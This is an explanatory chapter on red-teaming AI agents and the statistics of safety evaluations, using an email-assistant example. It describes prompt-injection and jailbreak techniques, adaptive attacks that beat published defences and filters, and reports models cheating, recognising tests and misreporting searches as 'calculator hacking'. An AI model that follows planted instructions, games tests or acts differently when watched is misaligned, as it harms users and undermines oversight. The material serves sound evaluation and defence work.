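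Public competitions bring in people whom no company would have thought to hire. They also show which attacks many people can carry out and which only a few can. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which 217 active players took on 11 challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Success rates were about 83% for manipulating a model's output and 75% for extracting protected data. However, competitors look for failures that win prizes, so a failure that earns no points may get little attention.

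Programs can run many more attacks than human testers can. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT takes a tester's goal, generates many versions of an attack, sends them and scores the replies. It can also repeat one attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work, which would be tedious by hand. But Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to decide which risks matter and to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet. When OpenAI's testers tried out the voice mode of GPT-4o, for example, they found that the model sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. A program that scored replies for forbidden content would not have been designed to detect this.

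Many campaigns mix the methods. At OpenAI, people write a first set of attacks by hand, and a program then generates variations to build a larger test.

### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models working as agents in 44 simulated settings. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Each agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. In one setting, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's records.

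The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They broke every model repeatedly, on every type of forbidden behaviour. In a direct attack, the participant talked to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the participant planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email. For instance, a calendar agent searched for local events, and the participant wrote one event's description to make the agent delete everything in the user's calendar.

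The paper reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have succeeded, of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were further apart, at 4.2% and 36.8%. The last figure is worrying for the email assistant, whose main threat is an indirect attack aimed at an action.

The counts that Gray Swan (2025) published for each model add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or about 3.5%. No weighted average of 5.7% and 27.1% can be that low, so the paper must have calculated those rates differently. It divides successes by "user sessions", which raises the rate if a session can contain several attempts. Someone who fails nine times in a session and then succeeds has a success rate of 10% per attempt but 100% per session. The paper also doesn't explain how it weighted its averages. If participants spent most of their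 attempts on the hardest tasks, an average that counted every task equally would be higher than the overall ratio.

The 27.1% can therefore be compared with the 5.7%, but it isn't the chance that any one planted instruction will work. Gray Swan's simpler measure, successes per chat, ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

There were too many attempts to judge by hand, so each task used a program that checked the agent's actions, three AI judges that voted on the conversation, or both. Participants who disagreed with a result could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to staff at the UK institute. Some participants still fooled the judges. In one task, participants had to make the agent break a rule against speaking French, and one had it repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, they had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin,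 but one participant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times the usual strength, so that a tenfold price seemed fair. The researchers found these cases by reading a sample of the submissions and do not estimate how common they were.

### Attacks that the user never notices

A second competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), dealt only with indirect attacks and made them harder. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent mail. A planted marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees only an ordinary list of emails.

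The competition had 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email and shopping services, others worked on software, and the rest operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored the reply for concealment. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

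Participants successfully attacked every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The most successful type of attack was text that imitates the model's own reasoning, followed by orders to stop thinking about safety and by promises of reward or threats of punishment. Each type worked in only about 4% of the attempts that used it, so no single technique explains the results.

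The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Some attacks also worked across scenarios. Participants broke nine models across 21 scenarios with near-copies of one template, which tells the model it is in a simulation.

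Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on repetition was at least 50%. A red team that doesn't repeat its attacks would report them all as equally reliable.

Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers would have. Participants could read the conversation before the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The researchers therefore describe their success rates as an upper limit for attacks made in a single turn. The competition did not test attackers who can send a second email after seeing the answer to the first, and they might do better.

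### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this makes weak defences look strong, because a real attacker who fails will change the attack. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the defence. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

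An adaptive attack runs in a loop. The attacker proposes several inputs, scores how close each comes to the goal, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. In one version, researchers had a language model rewrite the best attacks so far. In another, they trained a model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

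For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences rely on prompting, either marking which text the model should trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

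Filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The adaptive search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

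One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action must have come from the untrusted text. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When the researchers gave the attacker a full description, the search soon produced instructions that told the model to ignore them if it was only writing a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

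In a smaller comparison on selected scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. But the human figure combines the results of many people, any one of whom could find a successful attack, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would do better than the automated search.

The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and their search for attacks on the filters used each filter's confidence in its decisions. Someone who emails a company usually gets no such feedback, but the company can't rely on this, because an attacker who buys the same assistant can practise on a private copy until an attack works and then send it to the company.

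Public competitions make up for some of the weakness of fixed tests, which is one reason the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the indirect-injection competition. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that competitions are particularly helpful for testing models that have become robust to known attacks.

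### Success rates in late 2026

Attackers still succeed against the newest models, though rarely against the most resistant ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a public competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, in about 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once.

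The tracker also covers jailbreaks aimed at getting help with weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic recorded no successful attacks using planted instructions on Claude Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test of planted instructions, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The two tests differ in their tasks and in what they count, so percentages from one cannot be compared with those from the other, or with those from 2025.

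Another way to express the difficulty is to estimate an attack's cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage, because a company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. For example, an attack that succeeds 0.3% of the time needs about 330 attempts on average, which may be very cheap if a program makes them.

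### What a reproduced success proves

When the email assistant's testers get the payroll file out in 20 of 50 repetitions, they prove that this failure can happen in the configuration they tested. If the company has promised that no file can leave without an employee's confirmation, even one file that leaves through an automatically loaded image refutes that promise.

The result applies only to the configuration tested, and a small change can make a large difference. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which tested attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with the model's reasoning setting on than with it off. Attacks against GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time in a single turn and 24.7% over several turns. If the email assistant's owner changes the model or its settings, the 40% no longer applies, but the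 old finding is still a good reason to test again.

The 40% also doesn't show how often the assistant will leak files in use. The testers chose that email because it worked, after discarding others that hadn't. The 1,000 hostile emails that arrive each year come from other people with different skills, and most may be much cruder. To check the threat modeller's 2%, the team would have to send a sample of emails resembling those the company receives, and even then the result would describe only last year's attackers.

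Testers also usually don't learn what caused a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful response, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. The outdated video component was an exception, because the testers knew what was wrong, and the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. But the developers can block the exact wording of the payroll email without knowing whether they have removed the weakness. However many failures the team finds, it can't conclude that there are no others.

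### The criticism that red teams test only the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta criticise AI red teams for looking for flaws in finished models. A model can resist every attack in a laboratory and still cause harm because of the way people use it or because an organisation responds badly when something goes wrong. The large competitions leave most of this out. Their tools and companies are simulated, and there are no security staff to notice an attack. In the indirect-injection competition, an AI judge decided whether the reply would have hidden the attack from the user, so we don't know how many real users would have become suspicious.

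A team that tested only the email assistant's model could measure the 2% but not the 90%, because the 90% depends on how carefully busy employees read. The team also couldn't find out who can turn off the confirmation step or how quickly anyone would notice a leak.

Microsoft's practice partly answers this criticism by showing that red teaming can extend beyond the model. Its testers attack whole products, including the ordinary software, and also play users who mean no harm. They have talked to chatbots as a person who is grieving or considering self-harm, and are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. To test an image generator, they wrote requests that didn't mention gender, such as one for a secretary and a boss, generated 50 images for each and counted how often the model drew men and women in each role. But Microsoft's programme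 is unusually large, and the review by Sinha and colleagues suggests that such breadth is rare.

Testing a model on its own can also be efficient. Thousands of companies may build on the same model, and the simulation template that worked in 21 scenarios shows that one weakness can affect many products. Finding such a weakness once, in the model, makes more sense than waiting for each customer to discover it. The finished products still need testing, however, because Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that an attack on a model may not work against the finished product.

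The criticism is harder to answer when it concerns institutions. At Microsoft, a red team looks for risks and separate product teams are responsible for fixing them. Further attacks on the model will not reveal whether a product team is short of time or has little reason to care. One response is to leave such questions to auditors, but Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to take on more of them.

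The users, at least, are fairly easy to include. The email assistant's owner could ask a group of employees to do their normal work on a test copy for a few weeks, after they agree that some of the incoming mail will be hostile. The red team would then count how often employees confirm a message produced by one of its attacks, and measure how long it takes for somebody to call the security desk.

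## What a red team that finds nothing has shown

Suppose the email assistant's developers fix the weakness behind the payroll email and the red team attacks again. The testers make 300 attempts, and none gets the model to follow a hidden instruction. This doesn't show that the assistant is safe, because a model that follows one hidden instruction in every 1,000 would also get through 300 attempts without a failure about 74% of the time. But the company can use the result to work out the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

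### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result becomes less likely as p rises, and statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983.

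For the email assistant, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, it could follow the instructions in up to 10 of the 1,000 hostile emails it receives in a year. If employees stop 90% of the resulting messages, one leak a year is still possible. If the contents can leave by a route that avoids confirmation, up to 10 leaks are possible. The test is evidence against the threat modeller's guess of 2%, because at that rate all 300 attempts would fail only about 0.2% of the time. To lower the limit to one email a year, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all of which failed.

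The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above 1%, a clean run of 300 happens less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that this assistant's rate is below 1%, which also depends on how likely the fix was to work in the first place.

The limit also holds only if the testers notice every success. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

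### Which attacks the limit covers

The 1% applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. If all 300 emails hid the instruction in the body text, the company has learned nothing about instructions in attachments. More generally, Kaur points out that a system might fail only on inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use, so a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the test inputs are like the ones in use.

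Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real messages. But those messages came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble what attackers send.

Attackers also change their methods. As with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a system that resists 300 old attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one that nearly always works.

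Even for the attacks they tried, the testers may have less evidence than 300 independent attempts would give. Suppose they wrote 30 emails and sent each to 10 fresh copies of the assistant. Attempts with the same email tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per email and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 attempts count as about 158 and the limit rises to 1.9%. If all 10 copies always reacted identically to each email, the testers would have only 30 independent results and a limit of about 10%. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation raises the limit.

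Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert, each based on the one before, as a single trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

Developers often leave out the information that readers need for such corrections. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. The model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the report doesn't include the number of those that were harmful. A reader can estimate what share of prompts can lead to harm, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

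### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to work out how much more the company should trust the assistant after the test than before it, because a confidence limit doesn't measure this. The ratio is the chance of the test result if the assistant has the higher of two possible failure rates, divided by the chance of the same result if it has the lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

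In Kaur's example, a system fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, finds no failures.

- With the higher rate, the chance of a clean result is 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.594.
- With the lower rate, it is 0.9995⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.771.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who considered both rates equally likely before the test would start with odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 0.77 to 1, so 520 prompts without a failure lower this person's probability that the system has the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

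The same test is far more informative about common failures. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, comparing each with half that rate. The last column gives the number of clean trials needed to halve the odds.

| Higher and lower rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean trials needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
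| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 138 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 13,862 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 138,629 |

Each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger. If there is a maximum affordable size, there must also be a rate below which no affordable test can deliver the required evidence. Kaur sets the maximum at 100,000 independent trials and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The boundary is then 0.693/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 0.0014%, which is one failure in 72,000 trials. (The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the 0.5 is there because the lower rate is half the higher one.)

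Most decisions require stronger evidence than that. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a clean result that cuts the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the boundary depends on the choice of 100,000. A program that can send a million independently written emails and check each result would lower the boundary tenfold. If human experts have to read every answer, even 100,000 is optimistic.

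The boundary also matters much more to some organisations than to others. At one failure in 72,000, the email assistant would follow a hostile instruction about once in 72 years, so the company does not need to test for rarer failures. At the same rate, a developer whose model answers billions of questions would see tens of thousands of failures.

A single failure is not much stronger evidence than a clean result here. One failure in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability of the 0.1% rate from 50% to 61%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the safer system, because the riskier one would have produced about five. Kaur is right that at a rate of 1% a clean result carries more evidence than one observed failure, but both results then favour the safer system.

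### Why a high success rate is not enough

The same formula works for skilled attackers if a whole campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If its campaign against a new system fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A passive test comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

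Suppose another team also breaks 90% of unsafe systems, but reports breaking 85% of safe ones too, perhaps because it counts harmless slips as successes. A failed campaign by this team gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Even five failed campaigns in a row give 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the other team. A company that looked only at success rates against unsafe systems would think the two teams equally good. If a team reported success 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems, its failure would not be evidence of safety.

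Kaur invented these percentages as illustrations. The calculations are correct, but one table caption wrongly describes the difference between the two teams as "two orders of magnitude". The table gives 3.17 bits of evidence for one campaign by the better team and 2.92 bits for five campaigns by the other.

To use the formula, a company has to know how often its red team succeeds against a system that really is unsafe. To measure this, it needs a positive control, which is a system known to have the weakness. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The company can use the assistant as it was before the fix. The payroll email worked on that version in 20 of 50 attempts. If the same email now fails in all of 50 attempts, the company can be practically certain that it no longer works as it did. But testing on the old version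 doesn't measure the team's ability to find a different weakness.

Estimating how often the team succeeds against a safe system is harder, because someone first has to establish that a system is safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for that rate, which makes the evidence look weaker than it may be. The calculation also depends on a fixed rule for scoring successes. If a stricter judge counts borderline answers as failures by the system, the failure rate rises, and a test that was too small may become large enough.

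### When two attack success rates are comparable

A company often wants to know whether one system is safer than another, or whether a fix made a difference. Comparing two failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one. According to Kaur, testers need about 3,700 trials on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

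Even with enough trials, the two rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The quantities behind the two rates must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

The paper shows that a published comparison of two methods for jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 model failed the requirement of comparable quantities. The first method had a success rate of 31% and the second 89%. For the first, the researchers optimised a string of text to add to each harmful request, then generated a single response. For the second, they generated eight responses per request at each of 49 model settings, used another model to pick the most harmful of the 392 responses, and counted a success if that one was harmful. A request that works only 1% of the time will succeed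 at least once in 392 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The figures therefore do not support the researchers' conclusion that the second method was more effective.

The paper's experiments suggest that much of the apparent effectiveness of jailbreaks can come from repetition. The researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They turned up the randomness of the model's answers, tried each request 50 times, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge.

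If each hostile email has a 2% chance of working against the email assistant, an attacker who sends 50 independent emails has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Both attack success rates describe the same level of risk, so a supplier who reports 2% per email does not have a safer product than a competitor who reports 64% over 50 emails.

Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. In another of the paper's examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of responses from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, giving 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. On the second, it detects 76% and wrongly counts 16%, giving 46%. Developers who report only the judge's overall accuracy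 would hide this difference in its error rates.

The test requests can also be invalid. The researchers found that one study's "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering it breaks no reasonable rule, so counting the answer as a successful attack makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers of widely used models need to know about failures far rarer than any they can expect to see in a test. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each test query, then extrapolate from the highest values to estimate it for the worst query in a larger set.

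An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose testers write 1,000 hostile emails and estimate each one's chance of success. The one-in-100 email, meaning the one that only 1% of the emails beat, works with probability 10⁻⁵, and the one-in-1,000 email works with probability 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus signs, the exponent has fallen from 5 to 3, which is a factor of 0.6. The method assumes that it keeps falling by the same factor each time the set grows tenfold:

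- one email in 10,000: exponent 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, a probability of about 1.6%
- one email in 100,000: exponent 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a probability of about 8%

The testers would therefore expect the next 100,000 emails to include one that works about one time in 12, even though they have not seen any succeed. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted on a suitable scale. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line.

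The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly by measuring how likely each query was to produce a particular sentence of instructions for making a dangerous substance. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the values, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than forecast.

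Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on toxic messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast of the worst case among 2,050 messages, based on 250 messages, was about 60 times too low.

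A small test set may lack a rare kind of input that a larger set contains. If one hostile email in 5,000 uses a trick that nearly always works on the model, a sample of 1,000 will probably not include one. The line fitted to the other emails then does not account for the trick. The highest values may also follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

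Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. However, they worked with models far smaller than the leading ones and acknowledge that a model could learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer.

Another approach is to cause rare failures deliberately and then correct the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that resembles the original but gives harmful answers more often. The researchers sample from the unsafe version and weight each answer by how likely the original is to give it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as one-thousandth of an answer. *Quantifying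 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance that a model will consume extreme amounts of resources by working through increasingly severe levels. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many failures may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

OpenAI has tried to make its test inputs as much like real use as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those observed after release. When a rate had changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better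 overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

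The email assistant's owner could do something similar by replaying last year's incoming mail through the repaired assistant, though this would cover only attackers who behave as they did last year.

### Models that behave differently in tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the email assistant recognised tests and ignored every planted instruction in them, a red team would learn no more from 30,000 clean attempts than from 300.

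Models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. This ability makes good results harder to interpret, although it does not prove that a model behaves differently when tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

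*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

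OpenAI got different results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models tested made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Giving it a purpose for the test raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often expressed mistaken ideas about a test's purpose.

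These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because the line about measuring agent behaviour also hints at the test's purpose. They also show that a test can make a model look worse than it is. A red team may find many failures because it confused the model about its task, or none because it revealed the test's purpose.

A model may also react to who seems to be using it. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with the research organisation Transluce in which they gave Claude models 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers, and the rest were invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary people. The tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. In one, the model chose what to do in a dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act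 that way.

This confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary people, but the differences were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence was 5 points lower, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With Emily Bender, the model was 14 points more likely to treat one as suspicious. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies, and reported confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of them.

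The effects are small, the tasks are narrow, and Zhong and colleagues do not consider the behaviour obviously harmful so far. But a tester would have difficulty noticing it. In the main experiment, the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Several of the newest models almost never mentioned either, although their behaviour still changed.

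The email assistant's testers can reduce these problems by working from ordinary employees' accounts and hiding their hostile emails among normal mail, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that it is a test. After release, the company can get evidence without this weakness by logging what the assistant does and checking whether it obeyed any real hostile emails. If the company finds no case among a year's 1,000 hostile emails, the rule of three puts the rate at which the assistant obeys that year's attackers below about 0.3%. But if the assistant does obey one of those emails, a real file will leave the company.

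## How a conformance audit checks a system against stated criteria

The red team attacked a test copy of the email assistant that had the confirmation step turned on. Its results give no information about the accounts employees use every day, where someone may have turned the step off. To find out whether anyone has, the company needs an auditor to check those accounts against a written requirement.

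### Subject, criteria and scope

The auditor and the company first agree on what the auditor will examine and what to compare it with. The usual terms come from ISO's guidelines. The scope is what the audit covers, such as which offices, systems and dates. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. Evidence is any verifiable record, statement of fact or other information relevant to the criteria. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and the conclusion is the outcome of the audit after the auditor has considered its purpose and all the findings.

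In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested outsider audits a supplier. A third-party audit is one that leads to a certificate or is required by law.

For the email assistant, the subject is the assistant as employees use it, and the criterion is that every account requires confirmation before mail leaves the company. The scope is every account in use on the day of the audit. This criterion works because two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same finding, whereas they could easily disagree about a criterion such as "the assistant is secure".

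ISAE 3000 is a standard accountants use to give assurance on anything other than past financial statements. Its text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). It requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve for an AI system, because nobody has a full list of what can go wrong.

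### Gathering the evidence

ISO recommends that the auditor first contact the company, check that the audit is feasible, review documents and write a plan. The auditor then holds an opening meeting, collects and checks information, and finishes with a closing meeting. The 2026 edition has more guidance than the last one on auditing remotely, which is often practical for software.

The email assistant's auditor would read the policy that requires confirmation, the administrators' manual and the records of changes to settings. These documents show what the company intended. Interviews can show what people do in practice. An administrator might mention that a sales manager asked to have the step turned off during a busy week.

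The auditor can also repeat the company's own tests. Suppose the company sends a message from a trial account every month to see whether the confirmation window appears. If the auditor does the same and gets the same result, the company probably ran its test properly. But repeating the test would not reveal whether the trial account has different settings from everyone else's.

So the auditor also looks at a random sample of real accounts, drawn from a complete list, because opening every one by hand would take too long. If an administrator chose the accounts, or if the list left out some from a pilot project, the sample might look better than the company's accounts as a whole.

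### Three accounts out of 60

Suppose the auditor checks 60 accounts and finds three with confirmation turned off. That is 5% of the sample, but the share across the whole company could be lower or higher. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for that share, is about 1% to 14%. If confirmation were off in 14% of all accounts, a sample of 60 would contain three or fewer such accounts only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were off in 1%, the sample would contain three or more about 2.5% of the time. In a company with 2,000 accounts, the interval covers about 20 to 280 accounts.

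The criterion covers every account, so a single exception would have been enough to show that the company did not meet it. Even if all 60 accounts had passed, up to 5% of the company's accounts could still have had the step off, by the rule of three. A better method for a software setting is to export the setting for all accounts and open a sample of them to check that the export is accurate.

The red team could not have found this gap because it made all 300 of its attempts on copies with confirmation on, and more attempts on those copies would not have helped. On the three accounts the auditor found, where confirmation is off, nothing would stop a model that obeys a hidden instruction from sending a file outside the company.

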